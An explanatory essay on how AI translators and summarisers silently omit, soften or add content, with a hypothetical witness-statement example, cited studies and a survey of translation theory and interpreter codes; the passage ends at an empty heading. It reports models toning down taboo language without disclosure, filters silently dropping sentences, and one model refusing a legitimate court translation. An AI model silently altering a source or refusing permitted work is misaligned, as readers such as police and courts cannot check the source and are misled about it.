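# Silent omissions and unflagged edits in AI translation and summarisation

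## Silent omissions and why readers cannot see them

AI systems now translate and summarise for people who cannot read the original or don't have time to. Some of these translations and summaries leave out part of the original, tone it down or add to it, without any sign of the change. The source text is the written or spoken original, and the target text is the translation or summary that the reader receives. An AI intermediary is any AI system that produces the target text from the source text by translating, interpreting or summarising.

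Two kinds of system do most AI translation and summarisation. Developers train neural machine translation systems on large collections of sentences paired with their translations. These systems write a translation one word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation given the source sentence and the words already written. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Its developers then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, to follow instructions, including requests to translate or summarise, and to avoid harmful language. Both kinds of system produce smooth sentences because they pick likely words, but neither in its standard form tracks which parts of the source it has used.

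### Omissions and their neighbours

Translation assessors classify errors by comparing the translation with its source. Many use some version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of error types that separates accuracy (whether the translation matches the source) from fluency (whether it is well written in its own language). *Using a New Analytic Measure for the Annotation and Analysis of MT* (Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues, 2014) defines an omission as source content that is missing from the translation, and an addition as content in the translation that is not in the source. A mistranslation renders the content wrongly. Untranslated text is text left in the source language that should have been translated.

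When an English sentence mentions a cat, translating the word into French as *chien* ("dog") is a mistranslation, keeping the English word "cat" leaves it untranslated, and mentioning no animal at all is an omission. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), the source of the cat and dog example, found that these three kinds of error made up most of the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-5 in its test. A French reader who knows no English will notice the untranslated word, but not the mistranslation or the omission.

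Omissions are hard to spot in a translation because they leave no words there to mark. The annotation rules in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reflect this. Annotators highlight the faulty words of each translation, but they mark additions only in the target and omissions only in the source.

The term "unflagged edit" is broader and covers any change of content or tone, whether a cut, an addition or a rewording, that the target text does not indicate. Softening is an unflagged edit that makes violent, sexual, abusive or political content milder than in the source. The error catalogues have no exact label for it. The closest in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors* is "under-translation", which means that the meaning has become too vague or lost its nuance. Disclosure means telling a party that the system left something out, changed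 it or was unsure of it, and where.

Some omissions are legitimate. Transius, a centre for legal translation at the University of Geneva, counts only "unjustified" omissions and additions as errors. Ulatus' *Omission*, a translation company's checking handbook, forbids the loss of even a character, yet encourages checkers to accept cuts of repeated or redundant material, with a note to the client giving reasons when there are many cuts. A permitted omission is one that the task or the parties allow, though translation theorists have long disagreed about how far that permission goes. An omission explained in a note to the client is also a disclosed one.

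### One witness statement, four translations

Suppose that a woman gives the police a statement in Portuguese, and that the officer on the case reads only English. A faithful translation would run:

> I came home at about ten. My neighbour was standing on the stairs and called me a filthy whore. He did not have the knife in his hand then. My brother was upstairs and heard everything.

Four systems translate the statement. All of them produce natural English, and each makes a single change.

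One translation drops the last sentence, so the officer loses a second witness, and nothing in the other three sentences hints at a brother. With the Portuguese page alongside, even an officer who knew none of the language could count four full stops against three. But that is weak evidence, because translators often join or split sentences for good reasons, and nobody counts full stops through a ten-page statement. The omission would be easier to notice if the sentence about the neighbour were missing instead, because the "He" that follows would refer to nobody. *Quality Scoring of Source Words in Machine Translations* (Jain, Sarawagi and Tomar, 2022) gives a real example of a noticeable omission, in which "Helping consumers to get redress" was translated into German without "redress", so the German does not say what consumers are being helped to get.

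Another system drops the "not", and the officer reads, "He had the knife in his hand then." Measured in words, coverage (the share of the source's content that the target conveys) has hardly changed, but the neighbour now appears to have been armed. Nothing in the English reveals the error, so the officer could discover it only through a conflict with other evidence, and might then doubt the witness before doubting the translation. Assessors disagree on how to classify such errors. Transius lists "opposite meaning" separately from omission. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of recent models' English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, also counts negation errors separately from omission or truncation, which was the most common major error, with 52 cases. A published omission rate may therefore exclude cases where a "not" was dropped.

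In the softened version, the neighbour "called me a horrible woman". The officer sees a believable insult but not a sexual one, which may change how the police classify the incident. A vaguer rendering such as "said something offensive" would have served the officer better, because it would give them a reason to ask what he said, which a milder but specific insult does not.

The last system's translation adds a reason: "He did not have the knife in his hand then, because he had left it in his flat." The witness never mentioned where the knife was. If the police search the flat and find nothing, the invented detail counts against her. Unlike an omission, an addition is visible on the page, but a reader could identify it only by comparing the translation with the Portuguese. Human translators also add information. In the sample that Lommel and colleagues annotated, they did so more often than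 the systems of 2014, perhaps to make the text easier to follow. Some current models have a similar tendency. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested eight models on the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. It found over-translation in 9.5% of cases for a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, against 2.7% for DeepSeek-v3, which does not write out its reasoning first. Outright omission stayed below 5.4% for every model. Extra material does less harm where the reader can see that it is extra. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), Google's Gemini often put alternative versions or pronunciation notes next to its translation. Few readers would take those for the author's words, but they could easily take the flat for the witness's, because it appears within her own sentence.

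### Why the reader cannot check

People who need a translation usually cannot read the source, so they cannot compare the two. Translators knew of this problem well before neural networks. Macklovitch (1995), in *TransCheck*, pointed out that spelling and style checkers are useless against translation errors, because such errors are "bilingual in nature" and lie in the relation between two texts. A translator who feared having skipped a paragraph had to compare source and target sentence by sentence. ISO's *Translation services* (2023), the final draft of an international standard on judging translations, likewise defines evaluation as a "bilingual examination" of target against source.

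A reader who has only the target text can judge only its fluency. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) explain that fluency is mostly a property of the target, while adequacy, the degree to which a translation preserves the source's meaning, is a relation between two texts, so even a close reading of the target alone cannot establish it. Clumsy wording used to be a rough sign that a machine translation contained errors, but as systems improved, clumsy wording declined faster than the errors did.

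Readers still judge translations by their fluency. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people five machine-translated news passages and asked after each one how much they trusted the passage and the system. The fourth passage varied by group: good, clumsy but roughly right, or fluent and misleading. Participants saw a human translation after each passage, so those in the misleading group could find out that they had been wrong. The researchers expected the misleading passage to reduce trust the most, but participants reacted strongly to the clumsy one and were much less concerned about the misleading one. The study was a pilot with one passage per condition, and only 434 of the 43,911 segments in the translations it drew from were fluent but misleading.

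A larger experiment points the same way and also shows the effect of knowing some of the language. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations, and asked them to pick the picture that matched. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one, a message meaning "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to the wrong picture. Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish detected the errors. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed errors of meaning, and those with none noticed neither. Both less proficient groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation misled them, and the type of error made no significant difference to how confident people felt. Everyone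 could see the Spanish throughout, so displaying the source is not much of a safeguard by itself. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people without Spanish relied on the output more because they did not know what else to do than because they believed it. The stakes were trivial, and the researchers created the errors for the experiment. A police officer might take more care, but would have no better way to check the translation.

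Silent omission is therefore a problem of oversight as well as quality. If the officer's superior, the prosecutor and the judge all work from the English translation, none of them will see the mention of the brother. Their agreement adds no assurance, because they all read the same incomplete text. A human interpreter who misses a word can ask the witness to repeat it, but Jain and colleagues note that machine translation gives no reliable signal when it has misrepresented part of a sentence.

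Automatic checkers can also miss omissions, even when they have the source. Gain and colleagues examined COMET, a program that scores a translation using the source and a human reference translation. They took good translations and replaced the source with an unrelated sentence. For German into English, the average score fell only from 0.89 to 0.85. When they restored the source and replaced the reference instead, it fell to 0.43. Across the languages they tested, the wrong reference changed the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source, so a checker of this kind mostly measures how closely a translation resembles the reference.

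The problem is smaller when the reader knows both languages. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court lets its clerks and magistrates use LLMs to draft translations between official languages they already master, according to *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026). A clerk there can catch a missing "not" that the officer with the Portuguese statement could not.

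### Error, filter or habit

Missing or altered content can have three different origins. The plainest is error: the system was meant to convey everything and failed.

A second origin of silent omissions is a filter installed to block certain content. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that two older models returned empty responses when translating a standard set of test sentences, with 109 from GPT-3.5 and 23 from Google's PaLM-2. All of these cases involved subjects such as sexual content, killing, drugs or explosives. The sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" came out correctly in Polish but triggered the filter when the target language was Czech. An empty response is obvious when someone translates a single sentence, but it becomes a silent omission if a program translates a long document sentence by sentence and joins the results. Some cruder filters use lists of keywords.

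The remaining origin is a habit the model acquired in training, without anyone writing a rule about the text. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 English sentences containing slurs, insults and slang, three times each, with no further instructions. Linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, on a four-step scale (polite, informal, derogatory, taboo). Paraphrases of taboo sentences were 1.7 steps milder on average, and those of derogatory sentences 0.87 steps milder. The model openly refused only 232 of 70,041 times. The experiment covered only English and did not test the cause, which is probably training towards polite and harmless answers. A translator with this habit would turn the neighbour's words into something like "a horrible woman".

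The target text does not show the origin of a change. That phrase could equally come from a bad guess at a Portuguese idiom or from a list of banned words. The origin matters because duties may depend on it. Whoever installs a filter knows that it removes text and can say so. Nobody can point to an error before finding it, but a provider could publish error rates. A developer can measure a trained habit but never decided to change this particular sentence.

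A system can also respond in ways that the reader sees. It can refuse the task, complete it and attach a warning, or leave a marked gap, such as "[insult omitted]", where the content stood. Wuhrmann and colleagues gave three models the same request about a Swiss ruling on child abuse. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused, Google's Gemma 4 complied but added a content warning, and Qwen3 complied without one. A refusal withholds everything but does not mislead the reader about what the source contains. A reader who sees a warning that the material is disturbing still cannot tell whether the text below it is complete. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to score whether models had sanitised the content, but gave up because the three LLMs that served as judges could not do so consistently, although the same judges had agreed almost perfectly on what counted as a refusal.

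Only the marked gap, among these responses, shows the reader where to look. Editions of the Pali scriptures have long used a version of this, replacing repeated text with ellipsis marks. When translations in *From Outliers to Errors* left such marks unresolved, the reviewers classed 60 cases as minor errors and 11 as major. Repeated text is easy to restore, which explains some of that leniency, but the marks also show readers that text is missing.

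### Summaries have to leave things out

Leaving out one sentence in four is a fault in a translation but not necessarily in a summary, which may still be too long. Ehud Reiter, a language-generation researcher, argues in *Dont ignore omissions!* that a summary should be judged by whether it contains the key content its purpose requires, and that dropping unimportant material can make it more useful. He also found that researchers pay little attention to omissions. His quick search of the papers at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, returned 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission".

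Researchers who want a number usually need a list of what should have been there. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) takes that list from a reference summary. It extracts the factual entities from the reference, *E*<sub>ref</sub>, and from the model's summary, *E*<sub>gen</sub>, and defines the omitted set as

*E*<sub>omit</sub> = *E*<sub>ref</sub> \ *E*<sub>gen</sub>,

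that is, everything in the reference that the model's summary lacks. The source does not appear in the formula. If the writer of the reference had also left out the brother upstairs, his absence from the model's summary would not count as an omission.

Which omissions are permitted depends on what the reader wants the summary for. An officer looking for further witnesses needs to know about the brother, while a landlord dealing with abuse between tenants needs to know about the insult. Often the system receives only an instruction to summarise, and the reader, who has not seen the source, does not know what to ask for.

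## What translation theory says about permitted omissions

Human translators face a similar problem, since clients rarely explain what they need from a text. An older school judged every translation by its equivalence to the source, a standard under which almost any omission is a defect. From the 1970s, other scholars studied what translators do in practice and what their translations are for, and concluded that some omissions are legitimate. They disagree about who may decide what to omit and whether the reader must be told.

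### Norms and the changes they allow

The Israeli scholar Gideon Toury helped found descriptive translation studies, which examines how people translate rather than how they should. *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation* (Toury, 1995) describes norms as a community's values turned into instructions for particular situations. They are weaker than rules and stronger than personal quirks. A translator who breaks one faces sanctions, which may only mean having to accept a revision, but in a serious case may mean losing recognition as a translator.

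Preliminary norms govern which texts a culture imports, whether translators may work from an intermediate version, such as the English translation of a Portuguese novel, and whether they disclose that they did. The initial norm is the translator's basic choice between following the norms of the source text and following those of the target culture. Translators who choose the source aim at adequacy, which for Toury includes the text's form as well as its meaning. Those who choose the target culture aim at acceptability and will almost inevitably depart from the source. Most translations are a compromise, and even the most source-bound ones involve some changes.

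Operational norms guide the decisions a translator makes while translating. Some concern wording. Others, which Toury calls matricial, govern whether a passage of the source has any counterpart in the target, where that counterpart goes and how the text is divided into sections. Matricial norms therefore cover omissions, additions and moved passages. Toury adds that norms may also determine how far the translation, or the material around it, mentions such changes. He treats this separately because a translator can make a cut without mentioning it. Cultures that tolerate cuts may differ on whether the translator must disclose them.

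Toury also warns that these categories overlap. A moved paragraph is an omission in one place and an addition in another, so an assessor who compares two texts sentence by sentence could report two errors even though the reader has lost nothing.

Norms differ in how much freedom they leave translators. Basic norms are more or less mandatory, secondary norms are common preferences, and the group merely tolerates some behaviour outside both. The more often translators do something, the stronger the norm behind it tends to be, though Toury admits that the field has no strict statistical method for measuring this.

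In *From 'is' to 'ought'* (1993), Andrew Chesterman of the University of Helsinki divides norms differently, into expectancy norms, which come from readers' ideas of what a translation should be like, and professional norms, which govern the translator's work. The professional norms cover accountability (being answerable to the people involved), communication (making the exchange between them work) and relation (keeping an appropriate similarity between target and source). These norms can conflict. In *Proposal for a Hieronymic Oath*, he later acknowledged that the then current models of translation ethics, based on representation, service, communication and norms, were also partly incompatible.

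### Purpose and the client's brief

In skopos theory, what a translator may omit depends on the translation's purpose (*skopos* is Greek for "aim"). Its founder, the German theorist Hans Vermeer, treated translating as an action that people perform for a reason, like any other. In *Starting to Unask What Translatology Is About*, he treats the wording of the source as secondary and gives the translator an expert's freedom to choose an approach, along with responsibility for that choice. In the version he developed with Katharina Reiss, a translation must first serve its purpose, then make sense to its readers, and only then agree with the source.

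Skopos theory does not favour cutting as such. According to a student report from the University of Mainz (2018), Vermeer held that one text can have many purposes and that imitating the source can be one of them. The Portuguese witness statement serves as evidence, so under skopos theory its translation would have to keep every sentence, including the insult and the "not".

The client normally sets the purpose in a brief. Christiane Nord, a German scholar who built on Vermeer's work, points out that a brief may be no more than a request for a translation by Wednesday. The translator then has to infer the purpose from similar jobs or ask. Someone who pastes a letter into a translation app gives even less information, and the app rarely prompts them for more. If the app produces pleasant, readable prose by default, that becomes the purpose of the translation, whether or not the user would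 have chosen it.

Critics also object that the theory sets no limit on what a client can ask for. Anthony Pym complained that it produces "mercenary experts" who will fight under any flag that pays them. Nord (2007), in *Function plus Loyalty*, takes the complaint seriously because, if the purpose justifies the procedure, nothing in the theory stops a client from having the source manipulated at will.

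### Loyalty to author and reader

Nord first proposed in 1989 that translators owe loyalty to the author, the client and the readers. She distinguishes this loyalty between people from fidelity, which is a relation between two texts. A loyal translator must foresee where departing from these people's expectations would mislead them, but doesn't have to do what each of them expects, which may be impossible when their expectations conflict.

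In *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*, Nord argues that translators have a duty not to deceive their readers. Conventions shape what readers expect of a translation, so a translator who breaks them must tell readers what has changed and why. What needs disclosure therefore depends on the audience. Readers don't need a note saying that a German verb has moved to the end of its clause, but if they assume a book is complete, they need to know that a chapter is missing.

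Nord's own work shows where such information can go. In 1999 she and her husband, the New Testament scholar Klaus Berger, published a German New Testament that departs from the familiar versions. Its 22-page preface explains the translation's purpose and methods. Where a passage allows two readings, they usually chose one, on condition that they disclosed and justified the choice, for example in a footnote. When they added the word "new" to a phrase about God's creation, they put it in square brackets.

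Even so, the translators decided which changes were worth marking. In the same passage, from the Epistle of James, they inserted linking phrases such as "Here is procreation too" without brackets, because Nord regards these as aids to comprehension and not as additions to the message. A sceptical reader might disagree, but would need to check the Greek to notice the insertions.

Nord also expects too much of the preface. The translation uses modern wording, such as "sex scandal" where older versions have "fornication", and one reviewer called this modern wording "completely idiotic". Nord replied that once translators have stated their purpose, critics can judge only whether the translation achieves it. But a stated purpose can be a bad one, and a preface doesn't help someone who reads a single verse quoted elsewhere.

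### Invisible translators and their prefaces

The American theorist Lawrence Venuti argued in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995) that English-language publishers and reviewers praise a translation when it doesn't read like one. The smoother the English, the more readily readers take the text for the author's own words, although a translator chose all of them, often to suit the tastes of the target culture. Venuti called this approach domestication. He preferred foreignising translation, which keeps the language strange enough to remind readers that a translator has been at work.

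Venuti was writing mainly about literature and the cultural dominance of English. His criticism of fluent translation applies to AI translation too, but his remedy, foreignisation, is less suited to it. A foreignised text can lack a paragraph as easily as a fluent one, and its strange wording shows readers that it is a translation but not what is missing. Readers in Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study lost more trust in clumsy translations than in misleading ones, so strange wording might make them distrust the wrong passages.

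Some prefaces and notes are more specific. Tan (2017), in *Censorship in translation*, quotes prefaces by two Chinese translators. Cheng Zongjia, who translated the memoirs of the American ambassador John Leighton Stuart in 1982, told readers that the text was faithful except that it omitted a foreword, an introduction by the scholar Hu Shi and some passages praising the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek. Feng Changhong's preface to a 1990 translation of a biography of Zhou Enlai mentions "appropriate adjustments" to passages that seemed too absurd, without identifying them. Cheng's readers know what kind of material is missing and could look for it elsewhere, but Feng's can't tell which passages were changed and so have reason to doubt the whole book.

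Zaixi Tan, who studies how censorship affects translation in China, sorts translations by how far they remain committed to the author. A full translation contains no changes due to censorship, or almost none. A partial translation omits, shifts or tones down material in ways that alter the author's intentions, whether a censor demanded this or the translator anticipated the demand. A non-translation is a text that is absent because of censorship. A "zero translation" is absent for an innocent reason, such as no translator having heard of the book. The last two terms can also apply to a single missing sentence or word.

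Under this scheme, a sentence blocked by a filter is a non-translation, and one lost through error is a zero translation. A trained habit of softening doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is neither an accident nor a decision about that sentence. The scheme depends on motive, and Tan concedes that even with human translators, a censor's cut is sometimes hard to tell from an ordinary one.

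### Three cuts compared

Suppose a German children's edition of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* keeps the voyages to Lilliput and Brobdingnag and drops the other two. Swift's Gulliver puts out a palace fire by urinating on it, but in this edition he uses a bucket of water. Many children's editions make similar changes.

Two real cases come from Nord's *Manipulation and Loyalty in Functional Translation*, an essay that Τάκη (2018) reprinted with a Greek translation. The Nicaraguan priest Ernesto Cardenal dedicated *En Cuba* (1972), his enthusiastic account of Cuba after the revolution, to the Cuban people and to Fidel Castro. The 1972 German edition has no dedication. In a 1979 book on philosophies of education, the Spanish author Fullat wrote that certain philosophers' positivism made him vomit. His German translators wrote that this positivism "is hard to bear".

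Nord judged the dedication and the insult herself. The other verdicts below are applications of each theory.

| Theorist | Shortened *Gulliver* | Missing dedication | Softened insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toury | Permitted where such editions are customary; declared only if custom requires it | Permitted if publishers of the time commonly made such cuts | Permitted if academic publishers commonly tone down insults |
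| Chesterman | Permitted if the cover gives readers the right expectation | Not permitted silently, because the translator is accountable to the author | Unclear: communication favours it, relation to the source does not |
| Vermeer | Permitted | Permitted if it serves the purpose of the translation | Permitted if it serves the purpose of the translation |
| Nord | Permitted if readers know that it is an adaptation | Wrong; the translator should have objected or refused | Permitted without a declaration |
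| Venuti | Acceptable only as an open adaptation | Objectionable because it hides an intervention | Objectionable for the same reason |
| Tan | Partial only if moral or political caution prompted the changes | Partial translation, if political caution prompted the cut | Partial translation, if self-censorship prompted the change |

The children's book is the easiest case. It fits Toury's description of a version "cut to the measure of a preexisting model" well, the model being the short adventure story for children. A short label on the cover is enough to declare the changes. "Retold for children" covers both the missing voyages and the bucket of water, which isn't in Swift, while "Abridged" covers only the missing voyages.

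The theorists disagree more sharply about the dedication. Nord suggests that the publisher may not have dared to offer West German readers a pro-Communist author in the early 1970s. If so, the cut served its purpose. But it was only one example of how the translation made Cardenal, an admirer of the revolution, sound like a moderate and rather critical observer. German readers were likely to mistake his opinion, and he was in no position to check the German. Nord concludes that the edition deceived both the readers and Cardenal, and that the translator should have argued with the publisher or, if necessary, turned down the job. A note about the missing dedication would have corrected one false impression but not the general one. Nord accepts that authors who trust their translators may agree to changes, so such an edition could perhaps satisfy the loyalty principle if Cardenal consented and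 the edition explained the changes to readers.

Nord's defence of the softened insult is less convincing. The translators expected Fullat to insist on the literal wording if they asked him. They softened it anyway, because a German scholar who wrote that way would lose credibility and they considered themselves responsible for his reputation in a culture he did not know. Nord adds that "hard to bear" is already close to the limit of what German academic writing accepts, so readers still sense how strongly he felt. That may be true, but she offers no evidence from readers. By her own rule, the translators should have told readers who expected his judgement at full strength that they had softened it.

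Even if Nord is right about Fullat, her argument doesn't extend to the Portuguese witness, whose reputation isn't helped by a milder version of her neighbour's insult. Nord's translators also considered a particular author and public, whereas GPT-4o-mini had no information about either when it made taboo sentences milder in the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues.

### From custom to obligation

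Toury and Chesterman describe how translators behave, which doesn't establish how they ought to behave. If every West German publisher in 1972 had cut pro-Communist dedications, the practice would have been normal, but Cardenal's readers would have been no better informed. Chesterman (2017) distinguishes a descriptive sense of "norm", a regularity in behaviour, from a causal or prescriptive one, a pressure that produces the regularity. Researchers can look for that pressure in people's beliefs, in explicit statements of the norm and in criticism of those who break it. But a community can sincerely enforce a bad norm. Chesterman (1993) gives competent professionals the authority to establish norms, but that doesn't settle whether they are right.

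Nord's rule against deception provides a better basis for an obligation because it rests on a separate moral premise, that a translator should not mislead readers. It needs descriptive research only to find out what readers expect. Its weakness is that those expectations can fall. If people came to assume that all AI translations soften insults, a softened insult would deceive them less, but they would still not know which sentences had changed.

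The other objection is that norms and loyalty assume that someone can answer for a choice. Toury describes translating as a social role that people learn and can lose. Nord calls loyalty a principle for relationships between human beings. Chesterman's proposed oath, named after Saint Jerome, would commit translators as the Hippocratic oath commits doctors. Professional codes make a similar assumption. *Translation Rules Are Ethical Decisions* contrasts these codes with the old ideal of loyalty to a text, which treats the translator as invisible and as no particular person.

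A translation system is not bound by an oath and has no professional standing to lose. Its developers reward some outputs and penalise others during training, which resembles Toury's sanctions, but a rater who sees only the translation cannot tell that a sentence is missing and so cannot penalise the omission.

This is a good reason not to assign the duty to the system itself, but it does not change what readers are owed. Expectancy norms apply to the finished text, and a police officer expects a complete statement whether a person or a program translated it. The people who build and supply the program can answer for it, much as Cardenal's publisher shared responsibility with the translator, but they cannot fully replace a translator who knows the text and can object to a cut. A company can publish the equivalent of a preface, describing what its system tends to leave out or soften. But nobody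 at the company has read the witness's statement, so the system would have to insert any square brackets.

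## What interpreters' codes require and what interpreters do

Interpreters convey speech or signing as it happens, and their professional bodies have written many of the norms that translation theorists describe into their codes. Unlike a translator, who can explain a cut in a preface, an interpreter in a courtroom or clinic has to deal with a missed sentence while people are still talking, so the codes also cover what to do after a mistake.

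The National Center for State Courts' *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* is a template for American courts. According to NAJIT's *A history of the code of ethics for judiciary interpreters*, the centre published it in 1995, after a researcher found in the late 1970s that interpreters in state courts had no quality standards. Its short, binding canons use "shall", and the commentary on them uses the milder "should". Fairfax County's *Code of Responsibility for Interpreters* has nearly the same text.

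The code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, AUSIT (2012), covers written translation as well as interpreting. A working group began to revise it in August 2025, according to *AUSIT Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct Review*, a notice from Australia's certification body, NAATI. American health-care interpreters have the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), published by the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC). The council's proposed replacement is the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*.

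### The rude and the redundant

Under the first court canon, interpreters may not alter, omit or add anything. The commentary applies this rule even to statements that seem obscene, rambling, incoherent or mistaken, because the English record has to reflect precisely what a person said in another language and that person has to be on an equal footing with people who understand English. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) gives the example of a defendant who starts shouting obscenities at a witness. The interpreter has to put all of it into English, even though this does not help the defence.

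The other codes agree on this point. AUSIT forbids interpreters to soften or strengthen a message, and NAATI's *Code of ethics explainer* applies the rule to a case where a client swears at the police. The interpreter has to interpret the swearing, even if they know it will get the client into trouble. In the 2005 health-care standards, NCIHC tells interpreters to repeat everything, even if it seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. An interpreter under any of these codes would have to give the police officer the neighbour's insult at full strength. Nord's defence of the translators who toned down Fullat's disgust would not excuse an interpreter who did the same.

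The codes differ over what has to be complete. None requires word-for-word interpreting, and the court commentary rejects it where it would distort the meaning. The court standard is the strictest, because interpreters must conserve "every element of information" as well as the speaker's style. AUSIT requires complete "content and intent", and it requires interpreters to keep hesitations and unclear statements in specific contexts, such as courts and psychometric assessments, where how someone answers can matter as much as what they say.

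The health-care council has moved further towards protecting meaning. Its 2005 rule covers "messages", while NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompanies the draft, tells interpreters not to add, omit, distort or substitute "ideas". An interpreter who merges two sentences with the same content has cut part of a message but arguably no idea. However, the draft's examples discourage that reading by telling interpreters to convey pleasantries and side comments with no apparent medical content, because these build rapport.

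The guidance on simplification shifts in the same way. Under the 2005 standards, interpreters should not replace a doctor's medical term with a simpler explanation unless the patient's language has no equivalent, though they may ask the doctor to rephrase. The draft suggests switching to the patient's preferred term as one way to support communication. That could help a frightened patient, but it also gives the interpreter a decision that the older standards left to the doctor.

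Nevada Courts make a small exception for emotion, which interpreters may convey "in a slightly diminished form". If a witness weeps, the interpreter should not weep too, because imitation might look like mockery and the judge and jury can already see the tears. This softening is sensible, but it works only because the listeners also have the original in front of them, unlike an officer reading a translated statement.

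The Australian code treats written translation slightly differently. AUSIT requires translators to render the source's meaning and intention completely, in keeping with the purpose the client has specified. This is close to skopos theory, with completeness added as a limit. Translators must also use their judgement to alert the client to ambiguities, factual errors or discriminatory language in the source, unless the client needs a certified exact reproduction. A translator who finds a passage offensive can therefore raise it with the client without changing it.

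### Correcting mistakes

Under all the codes, interpreters should correct their own errors. The commentary in the court template includes a duty to correct any error that the interpreter discovers during the proceeding. U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters*, which apply in federal courts, put this duty in the rule itself. Nevada Courts add that the correction should come "in a timely fashion". AUSIT requires interpreters and translators to acknowledge mistakes and promptly correct them, and does not limit this to mistakes found during the assignment.

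In health care, the 2005 standards give the example of an interpreter who omits an important word and corrects the omission as soon as possible. NCIHC's new draft instead has interpreters monitor their work and decide when and how to correct errors that affect the meaning or the participants' goals. Its prompts direct them to consider how important the error is and whether this is the right time to correct it. NCIHC's *Supplements*, written for an earlier version, add that they should consider whether a correction would disrupt the flow or cause confusion.

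An interpreter can have good reason to wait before correcting a mistake. Suppose a doctor is telling parents that their child has cancer, and the interpreter realises that she earlier got the name of the clinic's car park wrong. Interrupting to correct it would be unkind, and the correction can wait ten minutes.

Choosing which errors to correct at all is riskier. An interpreter may not know that a missing "before meals" changes how a drug works, and the people who would know can't tell that it is missing. An interpreter who wrongly dismisses an error as trivial knowingly leaves a silent omission. The court rule avoids this by requiring interpreters to correct any error they discover, though this causes more interruptions. The rule suits courts, where lawyers may later argue over a single word, but an error in a drug's dose can do as much damage as one in testimony.

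The draft does at least call for corrections to be open. It suggests that interpreters say they made a mistake and then give a better version of what the speaker meant. Just using the right word from then on would leave listeners with two conflicting versions and no explanation.

### Speaking for oneself

Interpreters normally speak in the first person, as if they were the speaker. When a patient says "I feel dizzy", the interpreter also says "I feel dizzy". Interpreters must therefore make clear when "I" means the interpreter. NCIHC's 2005 standards offer the wording "I, the interpreter, did not understand", which the interpreter says to all parties before asking for an explanation.

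Court interpreters have less freedom to speak for themselves. They may ask a speaker to slow down or repeat something, correct their own errors, or tell the court that they doubt they can do the job. When they do, the National Center for State Courts requires them to make clear that they are speaking for themselves. They should ask the court's permission before explaining a problem such as a word with no English equivalent. They may not give legal advice or explain the purpose of a form.

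AUSIT likewise excludes advice and advocacy. An interpreter who asks for clarification must tell all participants, and must keep them informed of side comments and of attempts to draw the interpreter into a private conversation. However, when a party brings its own interpreter to a business or intergovernmental meeting, the interpreter may pass on the other side's asides to that party. An interpreter with a second job in the same organisation may not switch roles without notice.

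Health-care interpreters are allowed to do more, so they have more to disclose. The 2005 standards already let them speak out to protect a patient from serious harm, for example when staff have overlooked a life-threatening allergy. The draft reserves advocacy for serious and imminent harm that remains unaddressed after the interpreter has raised it, and encourages milder steps first. NCIHC's supplements describe an interpreter who wonders whether a patient should be taking two blood thinners. The interpreter asks the doctor whether this is safe and interprets the question for the patient, so that both know what was asked.

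The draft also asks interpreters to consider when they need to tell people about the techniques they used to clarify meaning. If an interpreter replaces a proverb with an explanation, the doctor may need to know that the patient used a proverb. This request goes further than any of the older texts and comes close to Nord's rule that translators should tell readers about changes they would not expect.

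### What interpreters leave out

Napier and Barker (2004), in *Sign Language Interpreting*, filmed ten interpreters working between English and Auslan (Australian Sign Language) and examined how often they omitted material and how aware they were of doing so. They were interpreting a university lecture, which is dense, full of specialist terms and impossible to pause every few seconds.

In *Interpreting omissions*, Napier (2004) argues that some omissions are a linguistic strategy rather than a failure. She expected the interpreters' familiarity with the setting and subject to influence what they left out. She classifies omissions into five types. The examples in the table are invented.

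| Type of omission | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious strategic | The interpreter decides that leaving something out will make the message clearer | The lecturer makes a point twice and the interpreter signs it once |
| Conscious intentional | The interpreter doesn't understand a term or can't find an equivalent | The interpreter skips "meiosis" |
| Conscious unintentional | The interpreter holds something back to wait for more context, then loses it | A researcher's name never reaches the students |
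| Conscious receptive | The interpreter can't make out what the speaker said | A cough drowns out a date |
| Unconscious | The interpreter doesn't realise that anything is missing | An exception to a rule disappears |

Strategic omission is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the codes, but it resembles what Toury's translators do when they follow the habits of the target language. Spoken lectures contain repetition that a signed version may not need. But the interpreter is guessing what the student needs, and a student preparing for an exam might want the lecturer's exact term even if the explanation that followed made the idea clear.

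The study is small, and people asked about a gap afterwards may remember a slip as a decision. But the distinction is useful because interpreters can disclose only the omissions they are aware of. An interpreter who knowingly skips "meiosis" can tell the student that a technical term is missing, or spell it out, but one who never registered the exception can't mention it.

### Errors in medical visits

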